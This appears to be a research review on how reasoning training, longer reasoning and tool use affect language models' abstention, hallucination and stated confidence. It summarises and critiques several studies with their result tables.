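| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, rewritten problems | Accuracy, ordinary mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53% → 50% |
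| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 34% → 32% |

For the three larger models, a small change to the data had a very large effect. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on average and by more on some sets, including 3 to 10 points on AMC 23, a set of 40 competition problems. Noisy data may have contributed. A manual check found that about 13% of the problems o3-mini had rewritten weren't properly unanswerable, so the training could reward a model for giving up on problems it could have solved.

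The repair barely worked for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which still refused only 1% of the rewritten test problems, perhaps because it wrote "I don't know" too rarely during training to learn from it. Its average refusal rate rose to about 90% when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data. But larger proportions can reduce accuracy on ordinary problems. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on them fell from about 55% to 45% when half of the training problems were unanswerable.

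Partly because mathematics training also restored refusals on SelfAware, Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Their tests don't establish this, because all the answerable questions were mathematics problems and all the factual questions were unanswerable. A model that had learned to refuse nearly every factual question, even easy ones, would also have scored 99% on SelfAware. A fair test would include factual questions that the model can answer. The result does show that a tendency to answer or refuse, learned on mathematics, can carry over to factual questions.

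### Smaller losses in a full training pipeline

The effect was much smaller in the open model Tülu 3. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used *AbstentionBench* to test its checkpoints from just before and just after reinforcement learning. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential details, such as a dog's weight in a question about its drug dose. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, counting any clear expression of doubt as one.

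The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models that they were built from. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Comparison | Appropriate abstentions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning | 53% → 51% | 74% → 75% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before and after reinforcement learning | 67% → 66% | 79% → 79% |
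| Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B and s1.1 32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning fine-tuning makes abstention worse by 24% on average, based on the last two falls of 20 and 28 percentage points. Papers on reinforcement learning often cite this figure, but developers used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to make each reasoning model from its instruction-tuned parent. The training examples were reasoning written by a stronger model. The fine-tuned models may have picked up a tendency not to abstain that the stronger model had learned from outcome rewards, or the examples may have contained very few abstentions.

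The Tülu 3 checkpoints isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which lowered abstention by only 1 or 2 points. Differences this small are hard to interpret because the judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Preference fine-tuning, the stage just before, had raised abstention by 10 points in both model sizes.

Several things could explain why Shi and colleagues found a larger loss. They explicitly offered "I don't know" as an option during training but never rewarded it, which gave the model many refusals to unlearn. They also trained only on mathematics, while Tülu 3's developers included instructions with checkable requirements. Shi and colleagues' strict definition of a refusal would also exclude expressions of doubt that the AbstentionBench judge would accept.

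Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A user who sees only the final answer would miss this uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstentions in both reasoning and ordinary models, so the reasoning models could recover some of the abstention they had lost.

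### Factual accuracy in released reasoning models

Giving more wrong answers is a different failure from answering unanswerable questions. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared released reasoning models with related models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They grouped the reasoning models by whether developers had trained them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL) or both. The table gives some of their results.

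| Training | Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT and RL | Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning off | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
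| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| SFT only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full combination reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it. But their comparisons are uneven. Both Qwen3-32B results come from the same weights, so they show the benefit of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training. DeepSeek-V3 is a finished chat model, not the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the training and couldn't control the data or the number of updates.

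They also treat a fall in accuracy as a rise in hallucination. Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, so a model that began to abstain would seem to hallucinate more. Some failures weren't false claims. In a sample of DeepMath-Zero's failures on SimpleQA, 17.8% involved a loop of repeated thoughts, which could use up the available space before the model gave an answer.

Reinforcement learning without earlier fine-tuning doesn't always damage factual accuracy. Damani and colleagues' mathematics run also started directly from Qwen2.5-7B, but its TriviaQA accuracy went from 57.8% to 58.3%, while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points. The two experiments used different training data and settings. During testing, Damani and colleagues also prompted the model again whenever they couldn't find a final answer, which may have turned some responses that Yao and colleagues would have marked as failures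 into correct answers.

Yao and colleagues measured calibration on TriviaQA by sampling ten answers per question and using the share that agreed as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042 higher for DeepMath-Zero than for its base model. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training, ECE was 0.026 lower than for its base model. These differences are modest and may not reflect overconfidence.

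They also claim that models trained with only one of the two stages partly lose internal information about their uncertainty. Their evidence is that a probe predicted correctness less accurately from these models' activations. The reported probe accuracies can't support this, because for several models they are identical to the models' own TriviaQA accuracies, including 34.4% for DeepMath-Zero and 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. A probe that was right only 15.5% of the time would also be very informative, since reversing its predictions would make it right 84.5% of the time. The table seems to list answer accuracy instead of probe accuracy.

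A result from OpenAI prompted much of this research. Yao and colleagues note that the company had observed more hallucination in o3 than in the earlier o1, while DeepSeek had reported that R1 was more accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, so OpenAI's comparison can't show how reasoning training affects a chat model. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still describes the effect of complete training pipelines on hallucination as debated.

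### Wrong answers and abstentions in newer models

Accuracy alone can't settle this debate, because it doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues published SimpleQA scores for four reasoning models, with no penalty for wrong answers and with a penalty of 1. Comparing the two scores for each model gives its rates of wrong answers and abstentions. The table uses results from prompts that didn't mention scoring.

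| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstentions as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 52% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave almost the same number of wrong answers, although Gemini got nearly twice as many right. On questions it didn't answer correctly, Gemini almost always gave a wrong answer, while Claude abstained about half the time. All four are reasoning models, so models trained this way can abstain at very different rates.

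Abstention can also depend on how a user phrases the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that don't exist. When asked directly whether such a thing exists, reasoning models were more likely than other models to abstain. But when a question presupposed that it exists, for example by asking for its meaning, date or place, they invented answers substantially more often. A user who has been misled into thinking something exists will usually ask the second kind of question.

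The cause could be the extra reasoning at the time of answering rather than the training. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this by letting s1.1 reason for longer before answering mathematics questions. Its accuracy improved, while its abstentions stayed flat on one set and became less common on another. Results for o1 were mixed. In *PhantomBench*, a larger reasoning budget didn't raise the hallucination rate. The open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at the medium setting than at the low one, although it often ran out of space at the medium and high settings.

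*HalluWorld* (2026) varied the reasoning budget for two more recent models on questions about a simulated grid, where the correct answer is always known. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions both with reasoning off and at the high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum setting. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. On questions that tested how it handled uncertainty, the rate barely changed, from 1.1% to 1.2%. In these tests, longer reasoning by itself did little to make models claim more than they knew, but the results are a weak guide to questions about obscure facts, because the models could look up or work out the answers about the grid.

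## Why long reasoning can improve stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six released reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of 1,000 questions. The paper reports that the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. This is the opposite of what one would expect if outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models overconfident.

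Each model answered a question, assessed its own confidence and picked one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The table shows three of the pairs on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where reasoning does little to improve accuracy.

| Chat model → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
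|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

Higher accuracy can't explain these results. GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA but still had a lower ECE. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence categories. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used a wider range of categories, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy above 60%, although its confidence rarely fell below 55%.

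### Checking the count

The preprint's tables list identical results for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. Accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC match to three decimal places on all six sets of questions. Two models wouldn't produce 24 matching numbers by chance, so one set of results is almost certainly a copy of the other. This error affects a third of the comparisons, but the abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* still gives the count as 33 out of 36.

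If ECE is included, the number of comparisons in which the reasoning model is better on every measure falls by one to 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a higher ECE (0.105) than the chat model (0.094) on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. Leaving out both QwQ and Qwen3 removes 12 comparisons, and the reasoning model is still better on every measure in 20 of the remaining 24, so the main finding holds despite the error.

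How models state their confidence matters more. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of a phrase, the ECE gap between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on TriviaQA almost closed (0.195 against 0.184). On NonambigQA, the reasoning model had a higher ECE in three of the four pairs, and GLM-Z1's was much higher than GLM-4's (0.306 against 0.217). But the reasoning model's AUROC was higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15, which means the reasoning models were better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, even when they were just as overconfident on average. Most experiments on outcome-based reinforcement learning use a bare number, so their ECE figures aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table.

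### How doubts in the reasoning change the number

Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to "slow thinking", which includes exploring alternatives, checking answers and backtracking. In one example, they asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500, and interrupted it at each point in its reasoning to get an answer and a confidence level. The model always answered Cleisthenes, which is correct, but its confidence rose when it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

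They then interrupted several models at eleven evenly spaced points, from before the first word of reasoning to the end. The reasoning models' calibration on factual questions generally improved steadily as they reasoned. The chat models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA they had their best Brier scores before any reasoning.

Reasoning can improve a model's stated confidence by giving it new evidence about its own answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that confidence before reasoning and confidence after it estimate different things. A model that solves the divisor question in 60% of its attempts should state 60% before it starts. Afterwards, it can judge that particular attempt. If it calculates that 360 has 12 divisors, then starts to list them and finds a thirteenth, it has good reason to think that the attempt went wrong. Even if it can't find the mistake,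 it can state low confidence.

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the reasoning matter by removing some of them and having R1-Distill-Qwen-32B state its answer and confidence again. They used GPT-4.1 for the more difficult edits.

| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
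| Without the final assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking did the most damage, leaving the model about as overconfident as it was with no reasoning. This resembles the theoretical model of calibration drift described earlier, in which a system only writes text that supports its first guess. Removing phrases of doubt also made the model more overconfident, but AUROC rose. On TriviaQA, the model then stated 95% or 65% confidence almost every time, and its answers were usually right when it stated 95% and wrong when it stated 65%.

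The two kinds of editing overlap. In a published example about Denmark's Order of the Elephant, removing the backtracking also removed every "I think" and "I'm not sure". GPT-4.1 had instructions to keep only the parts that supported the final answer, so it deleted the evidence the model had written against that answer. The experiment shows that the model's stated confidence depends on doubts in the reasoning, but it can't show which kind of doubt matters most or how the model learned to write them.

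In a further experiment, the researchers changed chat models' reasoning without changing any weights, by putting three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning in the prompts. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4, from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5. AUROC improved in all three. GLM-4's gain is partly due to its high starting ECE, which was only 0.084 with the original prompt, but 0.029 is as good as the result for GLM-Z1, the reasoning model from the same family.

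Switching reasoning on and off within one model gives similar results. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 had an ECE of 0.079 in thinking mode and 0.169 in its ordinary mode. That test used phrases without probabilities and wasn't affected by the copied results. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had a lower ECE in reasoning mode, as reported earlier. These comparisons are the best evidence that reasoning itself can improve stated confidence, separately from any effect of training.

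This is consistent with the earlier finding that token probabilities approach 1 once a model has argued for an answer. A model may be almost certain to write "Cleisthenes" after its reasoning and still state 75% confidence in that answer, because the reasoning mentioned another candidate.

### Imitation or reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model with the largest improvement in the first table, by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned a base model on 800,000 examples generated with an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, 600,000 of which contained long reasoning. The table compares this model with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model built separately from the same base model, so the comparison can't show whether imitation improved calibration or the chat model's own training damaged it.

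Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which Yoon and colleagues also included, provides a better test of reinforcement learning. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) confirms that its developers started from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and continued with reinforcement learning. Both papers tested the model before and after this stage. Each reasoning row in the next table is an average over four sets of mathematics, science or logic questions, and the two papers used different sets.

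| Tested by | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | TriviaQA | 72.7% → 73.8% | 0.042 → 0.052 | 0.782 → 0.795 |
| Yoon and colleagues | NonambigQA | 49.1% → 47.0% | 0.195 → 0.219 | 0.749 → 0.759 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning | 60.6% → 64.0% | 0.126 → 0.098 | 0.678 → 0.686 |
| Zeng and colleagues | SimpleQA | 7.3% → 6.8% | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.611 → 0.615 |
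| Zeng and colleagues | FreshQA | 36.3% → 36.2% | 0.483 → 0.442 | 0.769 → 0.789 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reasoning | 62.4% → 62.5% | 0.240 → 0.182 | 0.762 → 0.815 |

Yoon and colleagues' results on factual questions are weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the model slightly more overconfident, because the increases in ECE, 0.010 and 0.024, are about the size of the random variation between samples of questions. When the researchers drew five new samples from each set, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.014 on TriviaQA and 0.021 on NonambigQA.

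Zeng and colleagues found larger changes in the other direction. Accuracy on SimpleQA and FreshQA barely moved, so ECE fell because the model stated lower confidence, by about 8 points on SimpleQA and 4 on FreshQA. It remained badly overconfident on both. The improvement on reasoning questions is harder to interpret. Accuracy on AIME problems fell from 65.7% to 51.3%, which is odd after more training on mathematics. On the other three reasoning sets, accuracy rose by about 5 points, enough to account for most of the fall in ECE.

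They also tested DeepCoder-14B, whose developers used reinforcement learning on coding problems, a case missing from the controlled experiments on other tasks. Its ECE was lower than that of its starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on all six sets of questions, including AIME (0.222 versus 0.342) and SimpleQA (0.705 versus 0.719). But the result depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked for confidence in a separate turn after the answer, DeepCoder's ECE was 0.005 to 0.028 higher than its starting model's on all four reasoning sets.

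So for models that had already learned long reasoning by imitation, further reinforcement learning didn't consistently increase stated overconfidence and often reduced it. Imitation had a less favourable effect in this study than in Yoon and colleagues'. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a higher ECE than the chat model on both SimpleQA (0.702 against 0.623) and FreshQA (0.483 against 0.438).

Part of that difference comes from abstention. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the questions each model attempted, and the chat models skipped far more questions. The next table shows how many SimpleQA and FreshQA questions each model skipped.

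| Model family | Chat model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

On the questions that all three 32B models attempted, the gap between the chat model and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was smaller but didn't disappear (0.591 versus 0.640). On the questions that the chat model skipped but the reasoning models attempted, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 3.7% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged about 75%.

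Almost all the difference in abstention was already there after imitation training, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparisons, so reinforcement learning could have caused it only indirectly, through the model that wrote the training examples. The pattern was the same when imitation training started from a finished chat model. R1-Distill-Llama-70B left 78 questions unattempted, compared with 1,107 for the chat model of the same size.

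### When more reasoning makes confidence worse

Considering alternatives may improve calibration, but making a model reason for longer did not reliably do so in a test by Yoon and colleagues. They added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it continue. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its length.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On the science questions in GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose considerably more. Longer reasoning can help a model solve a science problem but can't supply a fact it never learned, such as who won a particular prize.

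Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average stated confidence. Average stated confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet between low and high effort, so both became more confident in the errors they never corrected. This selection leaves out the errors that longer reasoning fixed. The researchers also don't report AUROC, so confidence in right answers may have risen just as much.

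In one experiment, a fresh copy of each model read the original reasoning, searched it for flaws and gave a new confidence figure for the same answer. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. With a neutral prompt that didn't mention flaws, average ECE rose slightly. Explicitly searching for reasons to doubt an answer seems to help some models more than extra reasoning does.

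Models may need this instruction because they judge their own reasoning too leniently. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that R1-Distill models were much better at recognizing correct reasoning as helpful than at recognizing incorrect reasoning as unhelpful. If a model tends to judge any reasoning it reads as helpful, writing more reasoning could raise its confidence without improving its accuracy.

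Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) make the strongest claim against long reasoning in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They asked models to guess the confidence label (low, medium, high or very high) that scientists had given each of 300 statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar test about whether substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

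This is a different kind of overconfidence, because the model was judging how sure scientists are about a claim, not how sure it was of its own guess. A model could label every statement "very high confidence" and correctly add that its labels are probably wrong. These results also come from budgets below 2% of the 24,576 tokens available, so they are better evidence about brief reasoning than long reasoning. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% with 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum.

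Lacombe and colleagues varied the budget for only this model, but they also compared different models. On a scale from 0 to 3, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro overestimated the experts' confidence by 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the chat model Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.28 for the chat model GPT-4o.

When a model chooses how long to reason, a long chain of reasoning can be a useful sign that the question is hard. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, presumably because hard questions take longer. ECE stayed fairly stable up to about 10,000 tokens and then rose modestly for the smaller models, so the models partly took the difficulty into account. Forcing a model to think longer about the same question removes the link between length and difficulty, because the question doesn't get harder.

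### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare reasoning models with different baselines. Damani and colleagues compared models before and after training with a binary reward, while Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, which may have become overconfident during their own training. Suppose a base model has an ECE of 0.10, the chat model built from it 0.30, and the reasoning model 0.20. The reasoning model is then better calibrated than the chat model but worse than the base model, so both kinds of study would be right.

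The studies also mix the effects of training with those of reasoning before an answer. Separating them would require testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, both with and without long reasoning. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues tested all four combinations. The reward may make stated confidence somewhat less accurate but encourage reasoning that improves it by more.

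A binary reward might even indirectly make stated confidence more accurate. If checking makes success more likely, the reward will make checking more common, and the model will write down more of the doubts that its stated confidence depends on. This effect should be strongest on problems where checking exposes errors and weak on obscure facts. The results of Zeng and colleagues fit this prediction only partly, because confidence also became more accurate on SimpleQA, which tests such facts.

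The starting model probably matters too. Skywork-OR1 and DeepCoder started reinforcement learning from models already trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of long reasoning, whereas Damani and colleagues' main runs started from a base model. In their mathematics run, the model learned to solve more problems, but its stated confidence did not become informative.

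## Overconfidence in agents that use tools and write code

A reasoning model works only from its own text, while an agent also gets search results, error messages and other output from its tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects confidence by testing one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups. In the first, the model answered without tools. In the second, a prompt told it to use a tool, but its weights were unchanged. In the third, the researchers had trained it to use the tool with outcome-based reinforcement learning.

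The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so lower is better. The figures in brackets are its accuracy on all questions.

| Tool | Questions | Answering directly | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
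| Search | Natural Questions | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| Search | HotpotQA | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| Python | AIME 2024 | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| Python | AIME 2025 | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| Python | MATH-500 | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

Agents were more confident in their wrong answers when they used search and less confident when they used Python. Reinforcement learning strengthened both effects, making the trained agent about 5 points more confident than the prompted agent with search and 2 to 5 points less confident with Python. Training rewarded correct final answers in both cases, so this reward alone doesn't determine whether confidence goes up or down.

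The mathematics figures started close to 1, so they had little room to rise. But they started above the search figures and ended below them, so the two groups didn't simply converge.

Using Python made the model less overconfident about its errors, but not well calibrated. After training, the Python agent was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers. Its ECE on AIME 2024 was 0.692, almost the same as the trained search agent's 0.699 on HotpotQA.

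### Search results and error messages

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback that each tool provides. If an agent counts the divisors of 360 with code that tests every whole number starting from 0, Python stops with a division-by-zero error, so the agent can see that something is wrong. A search engine rarely gives such a signal. A query about who won a prize in 2018 will return pages that mention the prize, even if none of them names that year's winner. The agent may then treat the search itself as "due diligence" and take words that a page shares with the question as evidence.

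Code can also return a wrong answer without raising an error, as the researchers acknowledge. If an agent counting the divisors of 360 stops its loop at 359, it leaves out 360 itself and returns 23 instead of 24.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A direct test would compare the agent's confidence after an error with its confidence after an error-free run, or deliberately give the agent irrelevant search results.

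The researchers also blame noise in search results for the overconfidence, but one of their later tests fits this part of their explanation less well. They trained the search agent with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then gave it a live web search service, which they describe as noisier. On a checked subset of SimpleQA, its accuracy rose from 35% to 76% and its ECE fell from 0.61 to about 0.21. If the agent was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so it barely changed, from about 96% to 97%, while accuracy more than doubled. By the same calculation, the confidence of an agent built on Qwen3-4B changed more, rising from about 71% to 99% as its accuracy rose from 42% to 85%.

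A bigger problem is that the two agents differed in subject and training recipe as well as in tool. The search agent was trained on factual questions with the Search-R1 recipe, and the Python agent on mathematics with SimpleTIR. The experiment also didn't include a model trained by reinforcement learning without a tool. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with a binary reward and no search engine, its stated confidence rose to about 100%. So search may not have caused the rise that Xuan and colleagues found during training.

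The fall with Python is harder to explain without the tool, because Damani and colleagues' math model, which had no interpreter, also ended with stated confidence near 100%. But that model was larger and started from a base model. Evidence from one 3-billion-parameter model, including two tests of only 30 AIME problems each, can't establish a general rule about search and code.

### Browsing in larger models

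*BrowseComp*, an OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, also reported higher calibration error when models could use tools, according to Xuan and colleagues. But overconfidence varies widely among systems with web access. In *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart, nine commercial search products had calibration errors ranging from 9% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 66% for DeepSeek's standard search.

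*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) compares the chat model GPT-4.1 with the reasoning model o3, using the same prompt and the same two search engines.

| Model | Search engine | Accuracy | Calibration error | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Keyword search | 15% | 69% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | Search by meaning | 35% | 55% | 9 |
| o3 | Keyword search | 49% | 13% | 26 |
| o3 | Search by meaning | 63% | 17% | 24 |

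The reasoning model, o3, was far better calibrated than GPT-4.1. Its higher accuracy explains only part of this. With the worse search engine, o3 was 14 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 with the better one, but its calibration error was 42 points lower. This is evidence against the idea that training for reasoning generally makes search agents more overconfident. But the two models differ in much more than reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison what effect that training had.

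An overconfident search agent's stated confidence can still help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that when agents stated 90% to 94% confidence on BrowseComp, even the best model was right only 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%. A developer could therefore have the agent try again whenever it stated less than 95% confidence, without treating that figure as its actual chance of being right.

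*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) appears to provide the direct comparison that these studies lack. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 783 factual questions with and without web search. Search raised both accuracy and ECE, which rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5. Kale concludes that search made the models overconfident.

The reported figures don't support this conclusion. GPT-5 got 90.7% of the questions right with search, so even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its ECE and Brier score would both have been only 0.093. The reported values are 0.17 and 0.29, which are possible only if it stated low confidence in many correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Brier score of 0.41 is too high for the same reason, given its 86.8% accuracy. Either search made these models underconfident on many questions, or the table contains an error.

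*DualStake* (September 2026) reported that there had been relatively little work on the calibration of agents that carry out long web research.

### Judging a finished patch

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change about 107 lines across four files on average. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each patch (the set of changes made to the program's files) and estimated the chance that it was correct. This reviewer could read the files but couldn't run the code or its tests.

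The researchers also collected estimates before any work began, and from reviewers prompted to look for bugs. Some of the average estimates in the next table are the sum of the reported overconfidence and the success rate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
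| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After reading the patches, all three models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 points. Their estimates also barely distinguished working patches from broken ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). Accepting every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have let through 72% of the failed patches.

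Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models rank their work. All three had a slightly higher AUROC before the attempt, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch that looks sensible distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

Looking for bugs reduced this effect in some cases. One task was to make a missing book identifier appear in the results of a library website. The patch added one line to a list of fields, and it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the output, and lowered its estimate to 25%.

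On average, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. When most patches fail, a prompt can also lower ECE just by making the reviewer more pessimistic about every patch. GPT-5.2-Codex seems to have become more pessimistic overall, since its estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for broken ones. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for broken ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. These larger drops for broken patches suggest that the two models detected errors, but neither model's difference was statistically significant.

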